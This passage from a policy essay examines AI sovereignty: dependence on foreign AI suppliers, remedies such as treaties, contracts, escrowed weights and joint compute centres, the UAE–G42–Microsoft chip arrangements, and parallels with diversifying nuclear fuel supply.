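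Oil companies bought a resource that lay under the host country, while AI companies sell a product they bring with them. The paper acknowledges this difference, which weakens the buyer's position. A government with oil could threaten to withhold it, but most buyers of AI have nothing comparable to withhold. Because the paper studies marketing and history, it can show that companies make similar promises, but not how much control today's buyers have gained or lost.

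A Stanford brief comes closer to measuring that. In *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) reviewed public information on the main products that five American companies market as sovereign. By June 2026 they had found Nvidia "AI factories", ready-made data centres for AI, in 25 countries, and 18 projects under OpenAI's programme for governments.

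| Product | What the buyer gains | What remains with the seller |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia AI factory | A data centre at home, often run by a national telecoms company | Chips and software that are costly to replace with a rival's |
| OpenAI for Countries | Models adapted to local needs, in some cases running on local servers | The models, which the buyer cannot inspect or modify |
| American cloud with added controls | Data processed in the country, sometimes with encryption keys that the customer holds | Ownership and operation, still exposed to US law |
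| Local company running American cloud technology | Local operators and more protection from foreign demands for data | The underlying technology |
| Disconnected cloud | Service that can continue if the link to the supplier fails | Possibly a way to disable it, since the technology is the supplier's |

Buyers benefit because their data stays in the country and some local developers get access to advanced chips for the first time. But the brief concludes that the products often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence. Microsoft and Amazon promise to contest any order to suspend their European services, which implies that such an order could come. OpenAI decided on its own to shelve its British data-centre project. Smaller companies that offer local alternatives also rely on foreign chips, cloud services or models.

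Meinhardt and colleagues worked from public information, so they could not show what the contracts say about a cut-off. Their institute has taken money from four of the five companies, and one of the researchers is a consultant to Google. These ties are a reason to be cautious about the brief's praise, but less of a reason to doubt its finding that the companies' products preserve dependence.

Critics of dependence can see this as confirmation, since companies have sold sovereignty while keeping control themselves. Belli (2026), in *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness*, distinguishes real sovereignty from the marketed kind by asking whether a project widens a country's choices, makes it easier to change suppliers and preserves openness without creating new vulnerabilities. The investor Nathan Benaich (2025), in *‘Sovereign AI’ is political branding*,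 is harsher and calls sovereign AI itself a form of digital colonialism. He gives the example of the United Arab Emirates, which he says is spending $20 billion on a sovereign data centre that relies entirely on American chips, software and infrastructure.

If even domestic companies depend on foreign chips and models, a state that regards all dependence as harm has no realistic way to end its dependence. It has to decide which kinds do the most damage, and Belli's questions are more useful for that than the colonial comparison.

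### When the state is in control

National control also strengthens whoever governs the nation. Slobodian notes that authoritarian governments have made the most effective efforts to bring the internet under national control, above all China's, whose firewall protected both domestic companies and one-party rule. *From Distorted Mirrors to Sovereign Reflections* (2026) accepts the colonial comparison but warns that governments increasingly exploit their citizens' data too, often together with large companies. There is a precedent in the oil industry, where, as Yew and colleagues note, Iranian nationalists repeatedly demanded more Iranian managers from foreign companies but not an end to repressive labour practices. When workers tried to form independent unions, the companies and Iran's political elite united against them.

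Grohmann responds by moving sovereignty from states to communities. Brazil's Homeless Workers' Movement teaches programming in poor suburbs and runs a service that lets households hire its members for building and cleaning work. It calls its aim popular digital sovereignty and pursues it sometimes with the state and sometimes against it. Indigenous nations in Canada have likewise asserted ownership and control of their data against the federal government since 1998.

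That reply defends the ideal but weakens the governments' case. If sovereignty belongs to communities, a ministry that buys a national data centre has not shown that its citizens are any freer. Governments have a simpler answer: citizens of a democracy can vote out their own leaders but not a foreign company, though this doesn't help people whose rulers do not allow free elections.

### Whether users chose the service

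Slobodian argues that the colonial comparison is strained because many people choose foreign digital services and like them, whereas conquered peoples did not choose colonial rule. People under direct colonial rule could hardly overlook it, while most users do not notice the collection of their data and get pleasure and convenience in return. Empires also governed through local partners who profited from them, so a simple division into foreign oppressors and local victims is poor history. Other critics add that the comparison portrays formerly colonised countries as helpless, or that "colonialism" does not fit without brutal physical violence.

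Couldry and Mejias answer that violence was only one of colonialism's methods, and that the core of colonialism was the claim of a few to the whole world's resources. On consent, *From Distorted Mirrors to Sovereign Reflections* argues that the average user cannot meaningfully refuse the infrastructure that banking, job applications and healthcare now require. Kwet adds that poor people often depend on a government or company for a free device, and so use whatever software comes with it.

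The answer about consent is convincing for some services and weak for others. Uganda had little real choice about its health agreement, while someone who watches videos for pleasure does have a real choice. But individual choice is not enough to answer the question for a state, because millions of people can each have good reasons to pick the best foreign service and still leave their country with no company able to replace it.

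The four complaints do not depend on coercion, because a supplier can also cut off a willing customer. The colonial comparison matters more to ACTS's further claim that digital sovereignty is a matter of corrective justice, meaning the repair of past wrongs. That claim requires a past wrong, so evidence that people freely chose these services and benefited from them would weaken it more than it would weaken the four complaints.

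## The case that guaranteed access is enough

Most countries import oil, airliners and many of their medicines, and few of their citizens feel unfree because of it. A country with no aircraft industry can still run an airline and decide where it flies. Defenders of access think AI can work the same way. They argue that a government should care about what AI does for its hospitals, schools and firms, and that it can buy those services from a company that has already paid to develop the technology. They see dependence as a practical risk to manage, as it is with oil, and not as a wrong in itself.

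### The economic case

*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites estimates that a single training run for a large frontier model may cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. It also reports that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A determined state can therefore always build last year's model, but by then the leaders will have moved on. Few states could do better, since the United States controls about 75 percent of the world's AI compute, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent, according to *blueprint for multinational ai development* (2025).

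Money spent on a national model also can't be spent on helping people use AI. Woodward and Rogoyski cite the Tony Blair Institute's conclusion that states will fall behind mainly by failing to deploy existing AI, rather than by failing to build their own. This is the best part of the economic case, because the benefits of using AI, such as a correct diagnosis for a patient, don't depend on where the model was trained.

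Ito (2026), a former Japanese diplomat who co-founded the company Sakana AI, argues in *Access, not ownership, key to AI sovereignty outside US* that leads in AI can vanish within months, so a country should secure reliable access to the best models wherever they appear. Ito calls this "optionality, not ownership". But Ito also wants governments to test models themselves and interpret their own sensitive data, which requires some domestic expertise.

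The argument also has a moral version. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who did nothing to create it. They distinguish this claim from any right to a say in how the technology is governed. If they are right, a cheap and reliable service could in principle satisfy the claim without any transfer of model weights.

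Their own examples fit that reading less well. The Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons, kept their obstetric forceps secret for more than three generations while women and babies died in difficult births. In 1959 an engineer at Volvo invented the three-point seat belt, and the company let other carmakers use the design without royalties. The benefit spread because Volvo's competitors made the belts themselves.

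A frontier model is easier to misuse than a seat belt, however, because it can help someone attack a computer network or design a weapon. A company can close the API account of someone who misuses its model, but it can't cut off access to weights it has released. Having more developers at the frontier may also push all of them to cut safety testing to keep up.

In *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, Frazier (2025) expects that if each state seeks complete control of its AI, defence ministries will get most of the money and attention, at the expense of health care and climate science. Each state's precautions would then give the others reason to take their own. This forecast is based largely on policy statements rather than on what national programmes have done. Frazier instead proposes tiered agreements in which sharing is the default and a supplier state must justify each refusal. Countries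 that accept more transparency would get more advanced technology.

### Proposals for sharing the benefits

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, is the fullest survey of such schemes. It defines AI benefit-sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or wider social benefits, and it groups the options by what is shared.

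| What donors share | Methods | Main risks and obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Resources for making AI | Pooled or subsidised compute, training for engineers, open data, details of training methods | More places could build dangerous models; compute is of little use without skilled staff |
| Access to finished AI | Apps, APIs, open-weight models, subsidies, lower prices in poorer countries | Misuse; little gain for people without internet or devices |
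| Financial proceeds | A share of company profits or tax revenue, paid as cash or aid, or through a global fund | Companies' duties to shareholders; disputes over who receives the money |

The report lists three motives for sharing: economic growth in poorer countries, technological self-determination, and the foreign-policy interests of the states that host frontier companies. Cheap access serves the first well but does little for the second, which requires resources that help a country develop its own AI. The third tends to bring conditions, because a supplier can offer access as a reward for joining a safety agreement or for siding with the supplier against a rival. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* explicitly makes access to advanced chips a key incentive in all four arrangements it considers.

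Access also costs more than it first appears. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. About a third of the world's people had no reliable internet connection. Existing help was small. The Export-Import Bank of the United States authorised less than $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023 to help other countries buy American AI.

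Poorer states have reason to doubt larger promises. In 2023, only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the UN's foreign aid target. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns, with anything above the cap going to a non-profit, but by early 2025 it was reportedly planning to drop the cap. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that planned around shared benefits could end up more vulnerable than before if the supplier withdrew them, and that a supplier could use the threat of withdrawal to extract concessions. They conclude that benefit-sharing will probably need commitment mechanisms, but leave the design to future talks.

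### Five ways to make access harder to revoke

Any mechanism for guaranteeing access has to bind a government as well as a company. *Access is Not Safety* (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, 2026) points out that a private company grants Europe access to the strongest cyber models under a revocable licence from a foreign government. Constantin reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (July 2026) that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

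Under a treaty guarantee, the supplier's government would promise to publish its grounds for restricting a model, consult its partners first and give them, say, 90 days' notice. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend published criteria, advance consultation, remedies and exemptions for allies, modelled on supply agreements in energy and defence. The supplier's government would want something in return. Some customers have something to offer. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, the world's leading maker of the lithography machines used to produce advanced chips. Others could bargain as a group, as *On the Path to AI Sovereignty, AI Agency Offers a Shortcut* (Anthony, 2025) suggests for countries in the global south.

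A treaty of this kind would address the complaint about cut-off, and a short list of permitted grounds would limit the conditions attached to access. Its weak point is the emergency clause. No government is likely to give up its power to stop a dangerous model at once, and each would want to judge for itself what counts as an emergency.

So far, governments have improvised arrangements for access to AI models. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) describes June talks about exempting a few partners from an American ban on foreign users, but reports no agreement. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes uncertainty over a "trusted partner" programme that gives companies early access to models. In October the Trump administration had still not published its framework for model access, and Conner (2026),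 in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, asked whether it barred companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

The United States kept the ability to deny its GPS signal in a crisis, and Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. Woodward and Rogoyski take this as evidence that assurances are never fully credible. But most countries have built no such system and use the signals of those that have.

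A provider and its customer can agree on a **contract with penalties** without waiting for diplomats. The provider would give notice before a cut-off, help the customer move to another service, and pay if it failed to do either. Penalties for poor service are ordinary business practice, and Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to seek notice and transition clauses where they can get them. Yet businesses that lost American models in June 2026 usually had no contractual remedy, because the provider was obeying a government order. A tougher contract could make the provider pay even then, but that would in effect be insurance, and the provider would charge for the risk. The customer would still lose the service, so penalties only partly answer the complaint about cut-off, and they don't address the other three.

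**Weights in escrow.** Companies that depend on a supplier's software sometimes ask the supplier to deposit the source code with a neutral agent, who hands it over if the supplier fails. A similar arrangement has been proposed for frontier models. The developer would store encrypted weights in the customer's country and divide the key among several trustees, who would combine their parts only if the customer's access were cut off. Both the developer and its government would have to consent. In January 2025 the Biden administration placed the most advanced closed weights under export control. The Trump administration rescinded that rule in May, but the US government still has the legal power to impose such controls.

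Escrow is a strong answer to the complaint that a supplier can cut off access. It also weakens the threats behind unwelcome conditions, because a supplier that carried out a threat would lose its secret. But trustees under the supplier's jurisdiction might obey an order not to release the key, and the deposited version might be old. The customer also needs the hardware to run the system. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running its open-weight model Kimi K3. In the foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of the United Nations University, writes that an openly licensed system can stay out of reach of most people because they lack the data, computing infrastructure and expertise to operate it.

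The most serious objection to escrow is that a government may cut off a model because it has discovered that the model is dangerous, and escrow would then permanently release that model to every affected customer. An exception for dangerous models would again let the supplier's government decide whether customers keep access. So anyone who defends guaranteed access because spreading weights is dangerous cannot easily support escrow as well.

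Several states could buy chips together and run models in a jointly owned centre, with agreed rules for dividing its capacity. Shared public computing already exists. Woodward and Rogoyski cite the European Union's joint supercomputing programme and a supercomputer in India with Emirati money and American chips. The centre would need permission from a frontier company and its government to hold the company's closed weights, but not to run open-weight models.

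Such a centre protects its members from being cut off only if it holds the model's weights, since its chips are little help if the model runs elsewhere. Its engineers would learn to operate and adapt models, but not to train a frontier model. The host country could still put its own users first, and the chip supplier could set terms for replacement chips.

**Customer states could have a seat in decisions about withdrawal**, through a council that had to approve a withdrawal or, in a weaker version, at least debate it. This is the only one of the five that directly addresses the complaint about lower standing. It is also the hardest to obtain, because the supplier's government would have to accept that other states could outvote it on a matter of national security. Under the weaker version, the supplier could still withdraw access over the customers' objections.

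Britain's experience shows how insecure a close ally's access can be. According to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), the Trump administration asked developers not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute before release, but later reversed that decision. Britain could get early access again only because the US government had decided to allow it.

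Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey would avoid the problem by having mid-sized countries train frontier models together and share the costs, access and main decisions. They object to access alone partly because it gives customers no influence over how a model is trained and tested. Members of the partnership would have a say because they would own the developer. The partnership is still a proposal, and it faces a shortage of chips, since Europe has about a tenth of the United States' operational AI compute. Training one model across several countries could pool Europe's chips, but nobody has yet demonstrated the newest techniques for this at the scale of the largest models.

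### A tax ministry loses its model

Suppose a ministry uses a foreign model to check 10,000 tax returns a day, and its staff can check only 2,000 by hand. Without the model, the backlog grows by 8,000 returns a day. In the table, day 1 is the first day of the cut-off, except under the treaty, where it is the day the supplier's government gives 90 days' notice. The escrow trustees take ten days to release the weights and get the model running.

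| Remedy | Day 1 | Day 30 | Day 365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8,000 returns waiting | 240,000 waiting | 2.9 million waiting, unless the ministry has found another model |
| Treaty with notice | Normal service | Normal service while the ministry tests a replacement | No backlog if the replacement was ready by day 90; otherwise 2.2 million |
| Contract with penalties | 8,000 waiting | 240,000 waiting and a claim for payment | 2.9 million, less whatever the payment has helped to clear |
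| Weights in escrow | 8,000 waiting | Model running locally; backlog steady at 80,000 | Model still running, but at least a year old |
| Joint inference centre that holds the weights | Normal service | Normal service, or rationing if other members need more capacity | Older model; replacement chips may be hard to get |
| Seat in the decision | No cut-off if the council refuses; otherwise 8,000 waiting | Possibly an exemption for public services | Normal service with an exemption; otherwise 2.9 million waiting |

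If the supplier invokes an emergency clause, the treaty row becomes the same as the first row. A contract is probably the easiest remedy to get, but it does the least for the service itself.

A health ministry would rank the remedies differently. A tax office can catch up on late returns, but a hospital that uses a model to pick out urgent scans can't wait ten days for trustees. It needs a second model already running on machines it controls, or enough doctors to take over at once. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store the weights for such a fallback locally, keep enough computing capacity to run them, and practise the switch regularly.

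By day 365 the tax ministry also has to handle a new year's tax rules. If it holds the weights and trained its staff before the cut-off, they can adapt the model themselves. The ministry then has weights, machines and people who know how to use them, which is already a limited form of sovereign AI. The most dependable version of guaranteed access therefore includes some of the capability that it was supposed to make unnecessary.

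## The case for capability at home under a supplier's conditions

A supplier can place advanced equipment in another country and still control how people there use it. This arrangement, conditional in-country capability, lies between buying a service from abroad and owning the means to produce it. Some of the recipient's engineers learn to run the machines, but the supplier keeps the design to itself, or the legal power to stop deliveries, and so has less to fear from misuse. Defenders see a practical compromise that the recipient can improve as trust grows, while critics argue that the recipient is as dependent as if it bought the service from abroad.

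### Reactors and sealed centrifuges

In its 2009 agreement on civil nuclear cooperation with the United States, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel. It then bought four South Korean reactors, which now supply about a quarter of its electricity. The UAE also secured the right to ask to renegotiate its terms if the United States gives better ones to another non-nuclear state in the Middle East.

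Saudi Arabia has refused to follow the Emirati example. Its energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, said in January 2025 that the kingdom would enrich uranium and sell it. The Wall Street Journal had reported in 2023 that American and Israeli officials were discussing an American-run enrichment plant in Saudi Arabia. In November 2025 the American and Saudi governments declared their negotiations on civil nuclear cooperation complete. The White House summary mentioned strong non-proliferation standards but not enrichment, so it left the main dispute open.

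South Korea built the Emirati reactors but cannot freely make fuel for its own. Its agreement with the United States, in force since 2015, lets it enrich American-supplied uranium only with American consent and only to below 20 percent. In November 2025 the US government said it supported a process leading to South Korean enrichment and reprocessing for civil purposes. This fell short of consent, and the support was subject to the existing agreement and American law. Neither South Korea nor Saudi Arabia has a commercial enrichment plant.

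A state can also host an enrichment plant without knowing how its centrifuges are designed. Urenco, which belongs to the British and Dutch governments and two German utilities, makes its centrifuges through a joint venture with the French company Orano. The venture has equipped plants in New Mexico and southern France on "black box" terms, which means that it makes the centrifuges elsewhere and keeps their design secret. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines call for this kind of protection.

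Black-box terms prevent copying but do much less to prevent misuse. A host that expelled the supplier's staff would still have a working plant and could try to reconnect the centrifuges to make weapon material. Centrifuges can run for decades, so the host would have little to fear from a cut-off for a long time, which is worrying for other states. The United States and France already had nuclear weapons when their plants were built, so their experience is poor evidence of how these terms would work in a country that others suspect of wanting a bomb.

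### Microsoft's investment in G42

The UAE is also the leading example of this middle position in AI. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the national security adviser and the president's brother, controls its main AI company, G42. American officials distrusted the company because of its Chinese partners. *Trump Administration Considers Large Chip Sale to Emirati A.I. Firm G42*, a press report reposted by Visit in Rajasthan, describes warnings from American spy agencies that G42 could pass advanced technology to China. G42 denied any connection to the Chinese government or military.

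In December 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that G42 would stop buying hardware from Huawei, the Chinese company that had supplied servers and other equipment for G42's data centres. The following April, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, taking a minority stake and a board seat for its president, Brad Smith. G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud. It also removed the Huawei equipment it already had, according to The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*.

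Both governments were closely involved. The Biden administration spent months negotiating security protections and the Microsoft partnership before it agreed to chip sales to G42. In a binding agreement, the companies gave both governments assurances about security and responsible use. Smith said in May 2024 that Microsoft could impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce them through arbitration in London, which would keep a dispute out of the Emirati courts. Microsoft therefore had a commercial contract with G42 and was also partly responsible for enforcing American policy.

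### The campus in Abu Dhabi

President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025 for the launch of a much larger project, the UAE–US AI campus. The plan was for data centres able to use 5 gigawatts of electricity on a 10-square-mile site. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) names G42 as the builder of the campus and several American companies as partners in operating it. The plan reserves the computing power for American hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud services, and for other approved cloud providers. An Emirati hospital would presumably use the campus as a customer of one of these companies.

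The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster that will cost $30 billion. Its first 200 megawatts, 4 percent of the planned campus, were due in 2026, and on 26 October EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still described them as expected. In November, the UAE's operating data centres had a combined capacity of 476 megawatts, according to Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر الخليج في قدرات مراكز البيانات بـ 476 ميغاواط* (2026). That is the most in the Gulf, but less than a tenth of what the campus would add.

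The war with Iran has changed the plan. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March, and that Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target in April. The site is near an air base that hosts American troops. Four people familiar with the project said the later phases would now probably be spread across the country, and officials were considering air defences and underground buildings. G42 said work was progressing as planned. Having data centres at home protects a state from some foreign decisions, but the state must also defend them.

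The number of chips has grown more slowly than the announcements suggested. The preliminary agreement of 2025 covered hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips. Press reports put the number at up to 500,000 a year, with a fifth for G42. In October 2025, Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* reported that the United States had approved exports only for American companies in the UAE, such as Oracle. The next month the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. At about the same time, Microsoft said it already had the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in the country for its own data centres, and licences to bring in the equivalent of 60,400 more. An authorisation limits purchases and does not show how many chips have arrived.

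If each GB300 chip needs roughly 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, G42's 35,000 chips would use about 70 megawatts, a third of the first section's capacity. Filling all 5 gigawatts would take about 2.5 million chips, or five years of deliveries at 500,000 a year. By then the campus would need to start replacing its oldest chips, so it would still need American permission after construction ended.

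In July 2026 the United States made that permission much easier to get. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lets Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, import advanced AI chips without a licence. The same applies to G42, its cloud subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, along with those companies' subsidiaries. The approval of government agencies does not cover state-owned corporations. Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026) advise exporters in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* that every end user, not just the buyer, must be on the approved list.

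The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027. To keep it, they must "become U.S. companies" by then or apply again.

### Six ways to stop the machines

The UAE has the buildings and much of the hardware, but other parties control most of the ways to interrupt the service. The timings below are estimates based on how the equipment works.

| Lever | Who holds it | How soon a cut would hurt |
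|---|---|---|
| Export licences | The US Commerce Department | At once for construction; after a year or more for machines already running |
| Cloud operation | Mostly American cloud companies, which must obey US orders | Minutes to hours |
| Software updates | Chip makers and cloud companies | Weeks to months |
| Replacement chips | Nvidia and other American designers, subject to US export rules | Gradually, over years |
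| Model access | The developer and the US government | Minutes to days |
| Staff | American employers and the US government | Days for outside support; longer where local engineers can take over |

Export licence rules are easy to change. The July rule took effect four days before its official publication, and the law exempted it from advance notice and public comment. A future administration could presumably tighten the rules just as quickly. A ban on new chips would not stop machines already running, so it would do the most damage while most of the campus is unbuilt.

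**Cloud operation** allows a much faster cutoff, since the operator controls the accounts customers use to reach the machines and can close them from another continent. An Emirati operator with its own administrators and backup systems would be safer from an order to an American company. The risk therefore depends a good deal on who runs each building, which "operated in partnership" does not specify.

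Withholding **software updates** is a slower threat. Chips keep working without new drivers, but leaving known security flaws unrepaired for long is risky, and new models may need new software. Singh and Sengupta argue that a state needs the lasting capacity to audit, retrain and adapt its models. Without that capacity, a state has to either accept updates it can't check or go without them.

If 5 percent of the chips failed each year and no replacements arrived, a data centre would still have about 77 percent of them after five years, but they would be far behind newer ones. G42 has looked for other suppliers, including AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm (Kachwala, 2025, *Abu Dhabi-backed G42 aims to diversify chip suppliers for AI campus*). All three are American, so buying from them reduces G42's dependence on Nvidia but not on the US government. Huawei would be the obvious alternative and the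 best protection against losing American chips, but one condition of getting those chips was that the UAE cut its AI ties with China.

**Model access** can disappear even when every machine is working. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude from the American withdrawal of June 2026 that a government can revoke access in days, without notice and regardless of alliances. A data centre in Abu Dhabi protects against this only if it holds the model's weights and has Emirati administrators. The UAE has published several open-weight models of its own.

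States can easily overlook their dependence on foreign **staff**. In October 2022 the United States barred Americans from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence, and within days the Dutch company ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers there. A similar order for the UAE would remove outside engineers at once. The effect would depend on how many local engineers had learned to run the site by then, and a recipient can train them without anyone's permission.

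The UAE also has leverage, because its police can reach the machines. In an open break, its engineers could try to wipe the servers and load open-weight models. A customer with only an API account could not do this, but the UAE would probably never receive another American chip if it did. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from a June 2026 workshop, makes the general point that a country may be able to use its leverage only once, since suppliers then turn elsewhere.

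A host can do much more with a seized centrifuge plant than with a seized AI data centre. The plant makes the same product as before, while the data centre may lose its best models on the first day and then falls further behind each year. AI suppliers therefore take less risk than centrifuge suppliers when they put their machines in a foreign country, and the host gets less security from having them there.

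### What the UAE gained and what it accepted

The clearest gain is access to chips that the United States still restricts for many countries. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reports that the UAE is the only country in the new US export category that is not part of the multilateral export control regimes. Israel and Saudi Arabia are not in the category. The change also makes it easier for the UAE to import military equipment and commercial satellites.

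The UAE may also get a new industry. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has presented AI services as a possible export business. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements in Abu Dhabi in November 2026 on energy, investment and public services. Regional funds were also reportedly discussing joining a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round for OpenAI. An ownership stake could give the UAE some influence, but the foreign partners in EURODIF, the French enrichment consortium, owned shares without ever learning the technology.

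In return, the UAE gave up Chinese suppliers and agreed to invest in American data centres. In February 2026, G42 built monitoring to American specifications into its own data centres. The State Department promised continued access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance" (Bloomberg Government, *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting*, 2026). The UAE must also power the campus. In *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, Zanon (2026) estimates that the campus could need a quarter as much electricity as the country now uses, about what the four reactors supply.

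The conditions extend to G42's customers. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), announced a rule on remote access to American chips through data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a licence requirement now covers data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule also requires licences for chip exports to five more countries, including Brazil and Singapore but not the UAE. A foreign government therefore decides which large customers an Emirati exporter of AI services may serve.

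Supporters say that these controls make wider access safe. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, argues in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) that the new status will improve AI security. His company benefits directly from the rule, but the argument has some force. The United States can demand monitoring from a company that wants more American chips, and it would lack that leverage over a company that had bought Huawei's.

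Security critics in Washington doubt that the controls are strong enough. Senator Elizabeth Warren cited reported concerns that sensitive technology could reach China. A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that the administration would no longer have room for internal debate over licences for companies like G42. The worry is reasonable because a licence application lets officials examine each sale before the chips leave, while monitoring may detect misuse only afterwards.

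Warren and her colleagues also object to how the UAE got these terms. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* states that Emirati-linked investors put half a billion dollars into the Trump family's cryptocurrency company four days before the inauguration, and that at least ten later policy actions benefited the UAE. The report is partisan, and the order of events does not prove that the investment led to the policy actions. But the accusation makes the arrangement less secure for the UAE, because a later administration could cite it as a reason to reverse the rule.

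Other critics think the controls are already too strong. The Next Web argues that each Emirati concession has won a permission that expires, even after the UAE pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. The record mostly supports this. G42 removed Huawei's equipment and accepted monitoring, and it still has less than a year of licence-free access. But each permission has been broader than the last, from a negotiated sale in 2024 to licence-free imports in 2026. That is a good result for a government that mainly wants advanced AI soon, but very little gain for one that objects to needing permission at all.

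Few other states could get the same terms. According to the Stanford memo, American assurances are unlikely to carry much weight unless each side has leverage over the other, and bargains over frontier AI are likely to work best with countries that have something the United States wants. The UAE has energy, capital and a military partnership against Iran. A poorer state would probably face similar conditions and receive fewer chips.

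The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reports that G42 executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies to keep access to chips after April 2027. A sale would meet the American condition and might make the chip supply more reliable. The data centres would stay in the UAE, but American companies would own most of the country's national AI company.

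## The case for several suppliers instead of self-sufficiency

Supporters of diversification see little need for states to build everything at home. They advise states to choose suppliers from a wider range of countries than G42 did, since its alternatives to Nvidia were also American. A threat to stop deliveries is much weaker if the customer can soon buy elsewhere. On this view, a state needs to be able to switch suppliers, which costs far less than being able to produce for itself.

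For AI, Woodward and Rogoyski recommend at least two independent suppliers, preferably under different governments, plus an open-weight model as a fallback. Even in the United States, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs national-security agencies to adapt commercial or open-source models from diverse suppliers. Nuclear power companies have tried diversification for much longer, and their experience shows that it can work but may take decades to prepare.

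### Four companies enrich most of the world's uranium

In 2022, Russia's state company Rosatom had about 44 percent of the world's uranium enrichment capacity. The European company Urenco had about 29 percent, China's CNNC 15 percent and France's Orano 12 percent. CNNC has expanded since then, but it mainly supplies Chinese reactors. A power company outside China therefore has three main sellers, and in 2022 Rosatom had more capacity than Urenco and Orano combined.

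The American experience suggests that changing suppliers of enriched uranium can be hard, even though the product is interchangeable. Russia was supplying about a quarter of the enriched uranium for US reactors when the United States banned imports of Russian enriched uranium in May 2024. The ban took effect that August, but the law allows waivers until 1 January 2028, mainly for buyers with no workable alternative. It caps imports under these waivers at about 476 tonnes for 2024, falling to 459 tonnes for 2027. Buyers needed the waivers because the other enrichment companies had little spare capacity and could not add it quickly. Orano, for example, decided in 2023 to enlarge its main French plant by about 30 percent and planned to start production in the new section in 2028.

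In November 2024 Russia restricted exports of enriched uranium to the United States. A customer that leaves a supplier gradually still depends on it in the meantime. The American ban on Russian uranium also released about $2.7 billion to expand enrichment at home, even though the United States had two friendly foreign suppliers.

The European Union has pursued diversification for longer, through its Euratom Supply Agency, which must approve nuclear fuel contracts and discourages heavy reliance on a single outside source. Yet Russia's share of enrichment for EU power companies rose from about 30 percent in 2022 to 38 percent in 2023, partly because some companies were building up reserves, then fell to about a quarter in 2024. The European Commission's 2025 plan for ending Russian energy imports set a deadline for gas but none for nuclear fuel.

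### How Ukraine changed its reactor fuel

Changing the supplier of finished fuel takes much longer. Russian-designed reactors (VVERs) take six-sided fuel assemblies, while most Western reactors take square ones. A new supplier's assemblies must also work alongside the old ones, because operators replace only part of the core at each refuelling and the two types share it for several years. Water has to flow through both at similar rates, and neither may bend so much that control rods stick. Regulators therefore want test assemblies to run for years in a working reactor before they approve a full load.

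Ukraine began this work in 2000 with American funding. Six test assemblies from the American company Westinghouse went into a reactor at the South Ukraine plant in 2005, and the plant loaded its first full batch of 42 in 2010. Two years later, inspectors found damage to some assemblies and the regulator stopped further loading. Westinghouse strengthened the design, and loading resumed in 2015.

When Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022, six of Ukraine's 15 reactors were using Westinghouse fuel. Ukraine stopped buying from Russia and ordered Westinghouse fuel for all 15. Two of the reactors were a smaller type that needed a different fuel design, and the first of these received its new fuel in September 2023. Ukraine could drop its Russian supplier quickly in 2022 because it had spent 22 years preparing an alternative.

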